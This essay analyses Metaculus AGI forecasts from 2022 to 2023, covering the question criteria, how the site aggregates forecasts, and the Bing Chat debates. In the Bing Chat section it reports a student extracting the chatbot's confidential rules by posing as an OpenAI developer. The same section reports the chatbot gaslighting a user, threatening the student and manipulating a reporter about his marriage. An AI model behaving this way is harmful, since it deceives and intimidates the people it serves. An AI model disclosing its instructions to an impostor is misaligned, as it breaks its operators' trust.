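# Metaculus forecasts of when AGI would arrive, January and February 2023

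## What the two Metaculus questions asked and how the site computed a date

Metaculus is a public forecasting site that Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright founded in 2015. Its users estimate whether or when future events will happen, and the site combines their estimates into a single running forecast called the community prediction. Two of its long-running questions concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do a wide range of tasks about as well as people. The weak-AGI question opened in January 2020, and the strong-AGI question, which sets a harder test, opened in August 2020. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Microsoft announced its own, Bing Chat, on 7 February 2023. In those months people cited the Metaculus dates as evidence of how close AGI was. The strength of that evidence depends on the exact terms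 of each question and on how the site combined many forecasts into one date.

Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, and nobody stakes money. Forecasters state probabilities instead of trading shares as they would on a prediction market. The people behind an AGI date are therefore self-selected, and their forecast is not a survey of AI researchers.

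Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a logarithmic rule for scoring forecasters. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to the actual outcome or, on a date question, of the height of their probability curve at the true date. The rule is "proper", meaning that people maximise their expected score by entering what they really believe. It penalises overconfidence heavily, since someone who moves from 99% to 99.9% scores 0.009 higher if right and 2.3 lower if wrong. Until late 2023 the site's main score was "Metaculus points", which combined rewards for beating a fixed baseline and for beating other forecasters.

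This incentive is small for the AGI questions. Forecasters receive no score until a question resolves, and the weak-AGI question is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. Under the current rules, the site averages a score over a question's whole scheduled life and counts the years after an early resolution as zero. A forecast that stood from 2023 to 2030 would cover less than 4% of that period.

### The weak-AGI question

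The Metaculus question *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. As of March 2023, it required a single system to pass four tests, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person.

- **A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.** In a Turing test, judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest that held its silver award for a program able to convince the judges through text alone. No entrant ever won it.
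- **At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge**, such as the Winogrande data set. Each item is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves: if a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" is the trophy.
- **A 75th-percentile score on the full mathematics section of the SAT**, the American college entrance exam (600 points in 2016). The system must work from images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are allowed if they are arguably distinct.
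- **All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge***, an Atari game in which rewards lie so far apart that learning programs long got almost nowhere. The system must learn from the screen and the standard controls, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays a game. This condition is meant to rule out four specialised programs packaged as one.

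The question resolves on either a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could pass. If people dispute a case, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date when the developers first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the judgement comes much later.

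### The strong-AGI question

The strong-AGI question has the same form, but its tests need only be ones that "at least some humans" can pass. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, reproduces the criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

- **A two-hour adversarial Turing test.** Participants may send text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human and expose the machine.
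- **Assembly of a model car**, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The system may use whatever robotic hardware suits the job.
- **At least 75% on every task and 90% on average in a knowledge test** by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
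- **At least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS**, a collection of programming exercises. Only the system's first answer counts, and under the strict measure the program must pass every check for that exercise.

One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the car. The "unified" clause applies here too. A special committee of the author and two experts can also resolve the question by vote, without a demonstration or a developer's statement.

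Metaculus has edited these criteria at least twice. The question opened in August 2020, but MMLU came out that September and APPS in 2021, so the present tests cannot be the original ones. A later, smaller edit appears in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the page as it was on 15 March 2026. The Turing test and the car task are worded identically there, but the knowledge test requires only the 90% average and no longer requires a minimum of 75% on each task, so a system with one very weak subject could now pass. The exact date of that edit is unclear. It makes the question slightly easier, though probably not by enough to matter to anyone who expected the robotics test to be passed last.

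In early 2023, ChatGPT and Bing Chat took in text and returned text. They could attempt, though not necessarily pass, four of the eight tests: the Loebner-style conversation and the pronoun puzzles on the weak-AGI question, and the knowledge test and the programming problems on the strong-AGI question. They could not take the SAT as required, from images of the pages, although a user could type the problems in. They could not see or play *Montezuma's Revenge*. They could have handled the typed part of the adversarial Turing test but not the pictures and sound, and they had no hands to assemble the car kit. Even a chatbot that was flawless in text would not have met the criteria for either question. Forecasters who had read the criteria were therefore predicting progress in vision, game-playing and robotics as much as in conversation.

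### From many curves to one date

Nobody enters a single date on these questions. A forecaster enters a curve that spreads probability over a range of dates, which for the weak-AGI question runs from March 2020 to 2200, with room for "later than 2200". Metaculus has users drag a slider to shape a bell curve, and they can add up to four more with separate weights. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), which drew on Metaculus forecasts, sets this out as a formula:

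f(x) = π₁g(x | μ₁, s₁) + … + π₅g(x | μ₅, s₅)

Here g is a logistic curve (a bell shape with somewhat fatter tails than the normal curve), μ is its centre, s is its width and π is its weight. The weights add up to one.

To get a single date, Metaculus takes a weighted average of the forecasters' curves and uses the median of the combined curve. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. The site's explanations from before 2023 and from 2026 both describe this weighting, so Metaculus very probably used it in early 2023 too. Metaculus staff have called the result a "time-weighted median", but that term better fits yes/no questions, where the site takes a weighted median of everyone's probabilities.

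The median is the date with half of the combined curve's probability before it, and the interquartile range runs from the date with 25% before it to the date with 75% before it. In July 2025, the combined curve for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2 May 2027 and an interquartile range from 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030. This meant a 25% chance that the date would fall after 9 May 2030. The width of the range reflects both disagreement between forecasters and the uncertainty in each person's own forecast.

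Because recent forecasts carry more weight, a small share of forecasters can shift the overall forecast substantially. The site's rule of thumb is that this takes about √N people entering or updating on a question with N forecasters, or about 32 people out of 1,000. The weighting formula gives half the total weight to the 42 of those 1,000 who forecast most recently.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people have forecast, and each spreads probability evenly over the next 40 years. The median is 20 years away. Ten newcomers then each spread probability evenly over the next 10 years. They make up 9% of the 110 forecasters, but their forecasts carry 42% of the weight because they are the newest. In the combined forecast, each of the next ten years gets about 0.58 × 2.5% + 0.42 × 10% = 5.6%, so the median is now 8.9 years away.

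| Situation | Median (years away) | Interquartile range (years away) |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 earlier forecasters alone | 20.0 | 10.0 to 30.0 |
| Ten newcomers join, all forecasts weighted equally | 18.0 | 7.9 to 29.0 |
| Ten newcomers join, recency weights | 8.9 | 4.4 to 22.9 |
| Ten of the earlier forecasters then re-enter their old curves | 13.2 | 5.7 to 26.6 |

Here the median fell by eleven years and then rose by four without any forecaster changing their mind. Someone who sees only the site's chart cannot tell such shifts from a real change of opinion. The problem is worst when a burst of publicity brings in new forecasters whose views differ from those of existing ones.

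Copying the community forecast reduces this jumpiness. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) criticises the site's scoring because a forecaster can do well by entering the community's number without thinking. One of its authors, then among the top 50 on Metaculus, judged that this strategy could take a new user into the top 100 within a few months. Each copy gives the old consensus the weight of a new prediction, and people who copy on many questions rarely return to update, so the forecast responds more slowly to news.

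Both effects appear in the Metaculus Journal's *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction*, in which an employee of the site recomputed forecasts with each user left out in turn. More than 90% of contributions changed the accuracy score by no more than 2%. Yet even with over 100 forecasters, one person could shift the score by 5 to 10%, and entering a forecast identical to the community's could have a surprisingly large effect. The analysis covers yes/no questions, and an average of whole curves should fluctuate less than a median of single numbers.

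Metaculus staff members Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred scored the community prediction on 88 resolved AI questions whose answers were numbers or dates. Its average error was 0.096 on a scale where zero is perfect, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range. They warned that a good record across such questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. That warning seems to apply clearly to AGI, because questions that have already resolved tend to have short horizons.

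### Why the date should slip when nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after t years is 0.9^t, which falls to one half at t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, so the median arrival date is about 6.6 years away. If a year passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing that changes the 10%, the median is still 6.6 years away, which makes the forecast date a year later than before. The date will keep moving this way each year until AGI arrives or the forecaster's opinion changes.

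How fast the median date slips depends on the shape of the curve. Someone who spreads probability evenly over the next 40 years has a median 20 years away. After a year without AGI, 39 years remain and the median is 19.5 years away, so the date has slipped by six months. The date can also slip by more than a year each year. If a forecaster gives even odds to the yearly chance being 10% or 2%, a year without AGI counts a little in favour of 2%, and the median date moves later by about a year and a half.

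For most forecasters, a date that does not change over a quiet year already reflects a shift towards expecting AGI sooner, so zero movement is the wrong baseline for judging the effect of ChatGPT. Correcting for this makes a trivial difference over a few weeks, but over a year the correction can be as large as the movement under discussion.

The steps Metaculus lists for computing the community prediction include no correction for dates that have already passed, so the slippage shows up only as people return and update their forecasts. Someone who entered the 10%-a-year curve in early 2020 and never updated it would, by early 2023, have had 27% of their probability on years that were already over. Such outdated forecasts make the median earlier than it would be if those people updated them. Metaculus has since begun to withdraw old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's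 lifetime, which is 18 years for a question that runs from 2020 to 2200.

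## How the median dates moved from spring 2022 to March 2023

Most of the fall in the median weak-AGI date came before ChatGPT was released. The median dropped from about 2042 to 2028 between early spring and October 2022, then another two or three years by 24 March 2023. The strong-AGI median fell about five years between April and November 2022, and about seven more by 24 March 2023. These figures come from people who happened to record the dates, and hardly anyone seems to have done so in January and February 2023.

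### The weak-AGI question

The weak-AGI median was 2032 in August 2020 and had moved as late as 2047 by October 2021. By 12 April 2022 it had fallen to 2036, six years earlier than shortly before, according to Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). By 18 April it was 2033. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

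Alexander suspected that three AI systems from that spring had caused the shift: DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and the language models PaLM and Chinchilla. Another possible cause was an early April post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk and now expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) reports that Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which members of a small community copy each other's alarm.

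The group of forecasters also grew, from 284 to 354 in the month before Leong's post. Basil Halperin asked in a comment on the post whether existing forecasters had moved their dates or newcomers with earlier dates had joined. If none of the 284 had updated, the site's recency weighting would have given the 70 newcomers, 20% of all forecasters, about 87% of the weight, enough to cause the whole fall. Some of the 284 surely did update, so the newcomers' actual share of the weight was smaller.

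The best record from 19 April onward is a log by the blogger Bill Benzon, who checked the median occasionally and published the readings in New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022). On the afternoon of 19 April the median moved from November to June 2032 in under three hours, and by early the next morning it had reached February 2032. In June it slipped back by eight weeks in three days. A difference of a few months between two readings is therefore weak evidence of what forecasters thought.

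The log has three later readings. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives a forecast of 2028 as of 31 October 2022. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) gives a median of July 2027. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gives the last reading, from 24 March 2023.

| Date of reading | Weak-AGI median | Recorded by |
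|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 20 April 2022 | 6 February 2032 | New Savanna |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | New Savanna |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | New Savanna |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | New Savanna |
| About January 2023 | July 2027 | Lawsen |
| 24 March 2023 | A little over two years away (2025) | Leong |

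ChatGPT came out between the October and December readings. The October reading gives only a year, so the median could have fallen by anywhere from two to fourteen months between the two readings. On 9 December, nine days after the release, Benzon judged that ChatGPT had moved the date "not by much". This is plausible, but the log only weakly supports it because the previous entry was five months old. Several people who replied to Leong's *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* (2022) also said their own dates had hardly changed.

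Lawsen's figure is the only one from January or February 2023, and its exact date is uncertain. Lawsen, an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, posted the essay on 22 March but had written the text earlier. It describes January 2029 as six years away, which suggests it was written around January 2023. The essay doesn't name the Metaculus question, but January 2029 fits only the weak one of the two AGI questions.

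If that dating is right, the median moved by about four months between 9 December and Lawsen's reading, less than it had once moved in a single afternoon. Between that reading and 24 March, it fell by about two years. During that period ChatGPT continued to spread, Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February, and OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March. The readings don show the separate effects of these events, but they suggest that the median fell little during the first weeks of ChatGPT's fame.

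Lawsen also read several points off the combined curve:

- 9% of the probability lay on dates that had already passed.
- 25% lay before August 2024.
- 41% lay after January 2029.
- 11% lay after 2050.

The 9% probably comes from old forecasts that nobody had updated, although some forecasters may have believed that an existing system already qualified. Removing the 9% leaves 91%, half of which is 45.5%, so the corrected median falls where the original curve reaches 54.5% (9% plus 45.5%). The curve was at 50% in July 2027 and 59% in January 2029, and a straight line between those points gives about April 2028. Old forecasts may have made the published date about nine months too early, which is more than the median had moved since 9 December.

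Some published figures for this period are unreliable. In July 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave October 2042 as the weak-AGI median from "about a year ago". Benzon's log lists the July 2022 median as March 2029, and 2042 fits the weeks before the April 2022 drop. Anyone who relied on the article would wrongly date a drop of more than a decade to the year after July 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

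### The strong-AGI question

Fewer medians were recorded for the harder question. In April 2022, a reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022), a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a median of 2045 and an interquartile range from 2032 to 2067. The research group Epoch AI recorded a median of 2039 that October, with a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by 2025 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2193. Our World in Data, a site that publishes data on global problems, gave a median of 2040 in November.

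| Date of reading | Strong-AGI median | Forecasters | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2022 | 2045 | No count found | Gaensbauer |
| 11 October 2022 | 2039 | 314 | Epoch AI |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | No count found | Hadshar |
| November 2022 | 2040 | 315 | Our World in Data |
| 24 March 2023 | About ten years away (2033) | No count found | Leong |

Only one person joined between the October and November counts, just before ChatGPT's release. By the site's rule of thumb, about 18 new or updated forecasts could have shifted the median substantially at that point. The seven-year fall in the median by March might reflect hundreds of people changing their minds or a few dozen. No forecaster count for either question and no dated strong-AGI median has turned up from January or February 2023.

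One participant in an undated forum thread, *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, quotes a strong-AGI date of 2038 and is puzzled that it comes eleven years after the weak-AGI date, which must then have been 2027. The only dated readings of 2027 come from December 2022 and about January 2023. If the thread dates from that winter, the strong-AGI median had fallen only slightly from 2040 by then, and most of its drop came later.

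Because the weak-AGI date had less room to fall, it also helps to compare the time remaining, which fell by roughly half for both questions. Between 9 December and 24 March, the wait for weak AGI shrank from 4.9 years to a little over two. The wait for strong AGI shrank from about 17 years in November to about ten. The weak-AGI wait had shrunk even more in spring 2022, from about 20 years to under seven.

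The two dates also fitted poorly with a third Metaculus forecast. Christopher King, commenting on Leong's March 2023 post, noted that Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weak AGI. Yet the medians put strong AGI about eight years after weak AGI, and superintelligence should not arrive before strong AGI. Some mismatch is normal, because the gap between two medians need not equal the median forecast of the gap, and each question has its own forecasters. But a mismatch of more than four years is a reason to doubt the exact value of at least one of these forecasts.

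### Extending the trend

Under the same post, the commenter Gabe M plotted the strong-AGI forecast over time and fitted a straight line to it. On that line, the forecast date moved 5.5 years earlier with each calendar year. Gabe M extended the line to find when the forecast date would equal the current date, meaning that forecasters would expect AGI immediately. The result was 2025.77, or 9 October 2025.

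The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the fitted line shows a wait of w years today and the forecast date falls by m years per year. The calendar also moves forward by one year per year, so the wait shrinks by m + 1 years each year and reaches zero after

w / (m + 1) years.

The crossing at 2025.77 lies 2.54 years after 24 March 2023. With m = 5.5, the wait on the fitted line must have been 2.54 × 6.5 = 16.5 years on that day, giving a forecast date near 2040. The actual median was only about ten years away, so the line was already wrong by more than six years on the date people were extending it from.

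The pseudonymous writer gwern saw an upside-down V in the plot. The forecast date had drifted later throughout 2021 and then moved sharply earlier, so a single straight line fit poorly. Gabe M refitted the line using only forecasts from 2022 on.

| Forecasts used | Fall per calendar year | Implied wait on 24 March 2023 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.5 years | 16.5 years | 9 October 2025 |
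| From 2022 on | 16 years | 10.3 years | 31 October 2023 |

The second line matches the actual wait in March 2023 much better, but its crossing date is nearly two years earlier because the two lines start from different points.

The commenters also disagreed about when the trend had changed. gwern placed the break around December 2021 but could not explain it, because the obvious causes, such as the releases of Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, came months later. dsj thought the data were too noisy to identify the month. He or she saw one steep revision in early 2022, after which the forecast date stayed roughly flat or slowly moved earlier.

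That interpretation fits the autumn of 2022, when the median stayed at 2039 or 2040. It fits the following months less well, since the median had moved about seven years earlier by 24 March 2023. Some of that drop could be noise, and a few more medians from the winter would show how much.

Extending either line also assumes that forecasters will keep revising in the same direction at the same speed. Someone who expects to give a much earlier date in six months has a reason to give it now. A steady trend in forecasts is therefore evidence that people have been reacting too slowly, and the trend should disappear once they notice. One anonymous commenter thought the slow reaction was reasonable because, until the public releases, most people couldn't try these models or tell real progress from the hype around products such as IBM's Watson.

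Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked users to predict what date the site's best forecasters would give for AGI on that day. When the question closed on 26 April 2022, the community expected the answer to be May 2035, with an interquartile range from May 2031 to October 2040. The answer was June 2030. With only two months to go, the community had underestimated how much earlier the date would become, though many of the 81 forecasts were probably old by then.

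### Forecasters outside Metaculus

Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, met on 21 January 2023 to update its own AGI dates at Epoch AI's request. The eight members who took part gave median dates from 2034 to 2060. The average was 2041, pulled up by the two latest dates, 2050 and 2060, and the median was 2038. Epoch AI combined the same eight forecasts by another method and got 2043.

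Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts. To pass, the system must seem more human than at least a third of the human participants to at least half of the judges. The group told its members to follow the spirit of this definition. The test has a tougher human opponent than Metaculus' strong-AGI question, but it does not require the system to build a model car. Because the definitions differ, Samotsvety's date of 2041 being close to the strong-AGI median of 2040 does not mean that the two groups agreed.

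The change since the group's previous forecast, which Epoch AI dates to September 2022, is more informative. Members then gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. The average median of 2041 implies that this chance had risen to about 50%. Samotsvety described the old numbers as "a bit lower", which seems an understatement. An influx of newcomers might explain the change on Metaculus, but it cannot explain this one, because nearly the same people took part both times.

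The group gave several reasons for the change. Members had spent more time on the arguments, including the worry that they mostly heard from people who expected AGI soon. They relied less on general rules for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, and more on thinking through AI progress year by year, including the risk of a war over Taiwan. They had also used the latest AI systems a good deal, watched others build products on them, and noted Microsoft's talks about a new investment in OpenAI. The group did not mention ChatGPT by name. Epoch AI considered the change of method a large factor, and it could have shortened the dates even if there had been little AI news that autumn.

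Other careful forecasters gave much later dates. Hadshar reports on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran until 31 October 2022, with 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 89 experts. One question defined advanced AI by criteria that were harder to meet than those for weak AGI but easier than those for strong AGI. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On the same day, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. The superforecasters' date was therefore 20 years later than the Metaculus date for strong AGI, even though their target was easier. That gap is far larger than any movement in the Metaculus medians over the following winter.

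## Did chatbots show that AGI was near? The arguments of early 2023

The weak-AGI median fell by about two years between roughly January and 24 March 2023, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat in the middle of that period. Forecasters' comments on the two question pages would be the best evidence of what they thought of Bing Chat, but no comments from January or February 2023 have been found for either question. An October 2025 copy of Metaculus' weak-AGI page shows that there were 565 comments but doesn't include their text. The arguments below come from blogs and from two forums where people discuss AI risk, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Several date from late March, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

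### What Bing Chat did

Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February and gradually let people in from a waiting list of "multiple millions", according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Microsoft's AI-powered "new Bing" be available to the public* (2023). Within days, users were posting screenshots of bizarre conversations. The programmer Simon Willison collected several of them in *Bing* (2023) on 15 February.

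In one conversation, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing Chat gave the date as 12 February 2023 but said that the film, due in December 2022, was not out yet. When the user objected, it changed the year to 2022, said the user's phone might have a virus, and eventually wrote, "You have not been a good user."

The other famous case involved Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had posed as an OpenAI developer, got the chatbot to print its confidential rules, and published them. When he later asked what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his tweets and called him a potential threat. It added that its rules mattered more than not harming him, and wrote, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

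Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1* (2023), a roundup from later that month, also describes a long conversation in which the chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy. Microsoft then limited users to five messages per chat and fifty per day.

Many of the people who argued about Bing Chat had never used it. They relied on screenshots that users had shared, which showed the strangest conversations rather than typical ones.

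### Was Bing Chat a fire alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. People in a room filling with smoke often stay seated because nobody wants to look foolish, and an alarm makes it respectable to leave. He expected no event to make it respectable in the same way to act as if AGI were near.

*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a LessWrong post written soon after Microsoft imposed its limits, argued that the event had happened. Bing Chat handled a tricky question about whether a man called Bob really loved dogs, which the post's author thought most children would fail, and it wrote much better than ChatGPT. The author inferred that it probably ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat had come out only a few months after ChatGPT and was more capable and worse behaved. The author wrote in a comment that another year at that pace would bring the world to the verge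 of superintelligence.

A commenter with no technical background described a similar reaction. This person had expected AI's big changes in about 2050, but ChatGPT moved the guess to the current decade, and Bing Chat moved it to the next five years. The commenter admitted that the original date was based mainly on "utter whimsy", which made it easy to abandon.

The weakest premise is about speed. A critic in the same thread pointed out that if Bing Chat was GPT-4, the improvement had taken a whole generation of models. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a refined version of GPT-3, which it published in mid-2020. The ten weeks between the two launches therefore reflect how quickly companies released products, while the underlying progress took more than two and a half years.

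The critic also thought the hostile character was not new, since GPT-3 could play similar characters with the right prompt. The post's author replied with a case that seemed to show more initiative. A user had asked Bing Chat to translate a tweet into Ukrainian without mentioning that the tweet was about Bing Chat. It looked up the tweet, identified itself as the subject and refused on the grounds that the text was offensive. The critic answered that the search might have been automatic and that an earlier OpenAI model had refused a similar request. But the author had seen conversations in which Bing Chat did not search, so the search may not have been automatic.

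Even if the author was right about the tweet, the bad behaviour had a more ordinary explanation. Human trainers had rated ChatGPT's answers extensively to make it polite and cooperative. Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead. In a comment that *AI #1* quotes, gwern guessed that Microsoft had rushed out a GPT-4 model with little training from human ratings.

On 28 February, Holden Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed gwern's guess in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*. He thought that the chatbot was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before, that the fix might be simple, and that the chatbot posed no risk of global catastrophe. He was disturbed that nobody could clearly explain its behaviour, while companies raced to build larger systems and might one day rush far more powerful ones to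 customers. This is a serious worry about control, but it doesn't justify moving an AGI forecast by any particular amount.

The evidence about chatbots' abilities was also mixed. One commenter asked Bing Chat to hide the word "potato" in an explanation of how airplanes work. It used the first letter of each sentence, but wrote only five sentences for a six-letter word and began four of them with T. It then wrote that the letters spelled "potato" backwards. The commenter later found that GPT-4 on OpenAI's site did much better.

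People who looked at the same chatbot's best answers and people who looked at its worst came away with opposite views of its intelligence. Another commenter suggested locating the disagreement by placing GPT-2, ChatGPT or Bing Chat, and a human on a single scale of reasoning ability. Someone who scores them 10, 11 and 100 has little reason to worry, while someone who scores them 10, 20 and 50 has a lot, and screenshots of chatbot answers could not settle which scores were right.

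The best argument for moving the date at all was that Bing Chat had kept up with the trend in language models. They had been improving steadily as companies made them larger, and nobody knew when that would stop. Bing Chat could have fallen short, so anyone who had been unsure whether the trend would continue should now expect AGI sooner. The critic accepted the logic but called the effect "borderline trivial".

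An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose two people give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2033 if the trend holds through GPT-4 and a 10% chance if it fails. The first is already 90% sure that the trend will hold, so when it does, their overall forecast rises only from 37% to 40%. The second gives the trend even odds, so the same result comes as a shock and raises their forecast from 25% to 40%.

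The critic who saw no fire alarm also fits this pattern, having already expected AGI fairly soon. The critic gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two to three years, 50% within ten to fifteen, and 90% by 2050. The median was therefore between 2033 and 2038, close to Metaculus' strong-AGI date that winter.

In the post of 24 March, Leong asked whether the Metaculus dates might be the fire alarm. Ben Pace replied on LessWrong that they obviously were not, because most governments did not know that Metaculus existed. On Pace's reading, an alarm has to change what people do. Another commenter cited a poll from early April in which 46% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. On the EA Forum, Greg Colbourn wrote on 25 March that the alarm had first rung inside DeepMind in 2017, or perhaps inside OpenAI in 2020.

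### The headline and the criteria

On 25 March, Jonathan Yan asked under the EA Forum copy of Leong's post why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI. Microsoft researchers had just claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and Yan thought that was already more than "weak" implied. Erich Grunewald replied the same day that the question was really about a list of specific tests, including the SAT from images and the Atari game, rather than weak AGI. David Mathers added that such tests matter little in themselves, and that people only presume that passing them goes along with the abilities that would transform the economy or science.

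If forecasters answered the question as written, a text-only chatbot should have moved the weak-AGI date only a little, because it bore directly on just two of the four tests. How little depends on how the tests relate to each other. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances that an AI system could pass each test by 2028:

| Test | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 60% | 90% |
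| Pronoun puzzles | 90% | 100% |
| SAT mathematics from images | 80% | 80% |
| Atari game | 50% | 50% |
| All four, if success on each is independent | 22% | 36% |
| All four, if any system that passes the hardest test passes the rest | 50% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the criteria argument needs an extra premise. It works best if a test that chatbots don't help with, such as the Atari game, will be the last one passed. If the tests are independent, passing two of them early makes the expected date noticeably earlier.

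One forecaster on the weak-AGI question did explain his reasoning, though some months before ChatGPT was released. In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), David Johnston wrote that his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one system that handled both language and games. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that did both. Johnston had forecast 2034 when the community forecast was 2042, and he moved his to 2026. He also admitted that he deferred somewhat to the community.

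Forecasters who read the criteria therefore sometimes still made large changes. Johnston moved his date by eight years because of Gato, which came nowhere near passing the tests. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT and Bing Chat should have mattered less to him than Gato, since neither played games. GPT-4 was more relevant to the criteria because OpenAI announced that it could take in images as well as text, which mattered for the SAT test.

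It is unclear how many forecasters were as careful as Johnston. Those who went by the headline, "weakly general AI", could answer from their own idea of AGI, and those ideas varied widely. The critic in the Bing Chat thread noted that under some definitions GPT-3 was already a weak AGI. Anyone who forecast on that basis would have put the date in the past. The median was more than two years in the future, so forecasters with most of the weight did not do this, but the median doesn't show how many of them read the question carefully and how many just had a more demanding idea of AGI.

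Later evidence weakly suggests that users thought about the headline. By October 2025 the Metaculus page displayed "key factors" that users believed would move the date. The one with the most votes was a war over Taiwan. Another, with 22 votes, was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, presumably a joke. Others concerned AI agents, computer chips and the power grid, and none of those displayed mentioned the SAT or the Atari game. This is weak evidence about early 2023 because two and a half years had passed and the voters may not have been forecasters.

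### "Update all the way"

Some people thought the Metaculus forecasters had moved too late. Yudkowsky made this criticism in April 2022, after the forecast date for weak AGI had dropped by several years. He wrote of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and wondered whether predicting what the forecast would be in three years might give a saner estimate. When the date fell again in May, after Gato was announced, he said his own view had not changed at all.

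The argument has two premises. The first is that forecasters could tell which way their date would move next, in which case they should have moved it already. The second is that the evidence was available early. Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus one, supported the second premise in a comment under Jotto999's post. He wrote that Gato only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years.

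Jotto999 objected on 20 May 2022 that Yudkowsky was criticising people who gave dates and probabilities while giving none himself. Yudkowsky answered that his April remark had implied the forecast date would move earlier again within three years, and that it had done so within a month. The commenter artifex was unimpressed, arguing that the forecasts were so volatile that a large move to an earlier date was very likely at some point in three years.

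Artifex later backed this up with readings from the strong-AGI question. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 at the time of the undated comment. The date moved seven years later within about two months, then most of the way back. That swing is as large as the fall from November 2022 to March 2023. Anyone who assumed that July that "it always gets earlier" would have been badly wrong by September.

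The first premise also needs a correction. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) called it a common misconception that people should never be able to predict the direction of their next change of mind. Their current estimate should equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, so they can expect a small change in one direction if it is balanced by an unlikely but large change in the other.

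Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will show AGI to be due in 2030 and a 20% chance that it will show AGI to be due in 2060. The forecaster's average date today is

0.8 × 2030 + 0.2 × 2060 = 2036.

A forecaster whose date is 2036 may know that it has a four in five chance of moving to 2030. Moving it there now would still be a mistake, because it has a one in five chance of moving to 2060 instead. A single drop after a good model is released therefore isn't a sign that forecasters were slow to update. A long run of drops with no reversals would be, but the strong-AGI date had reversed sharply in 2022. Carlsmith did accept that people who expect a future model to frighten them should already be about as frightened as they expect to be, on average.

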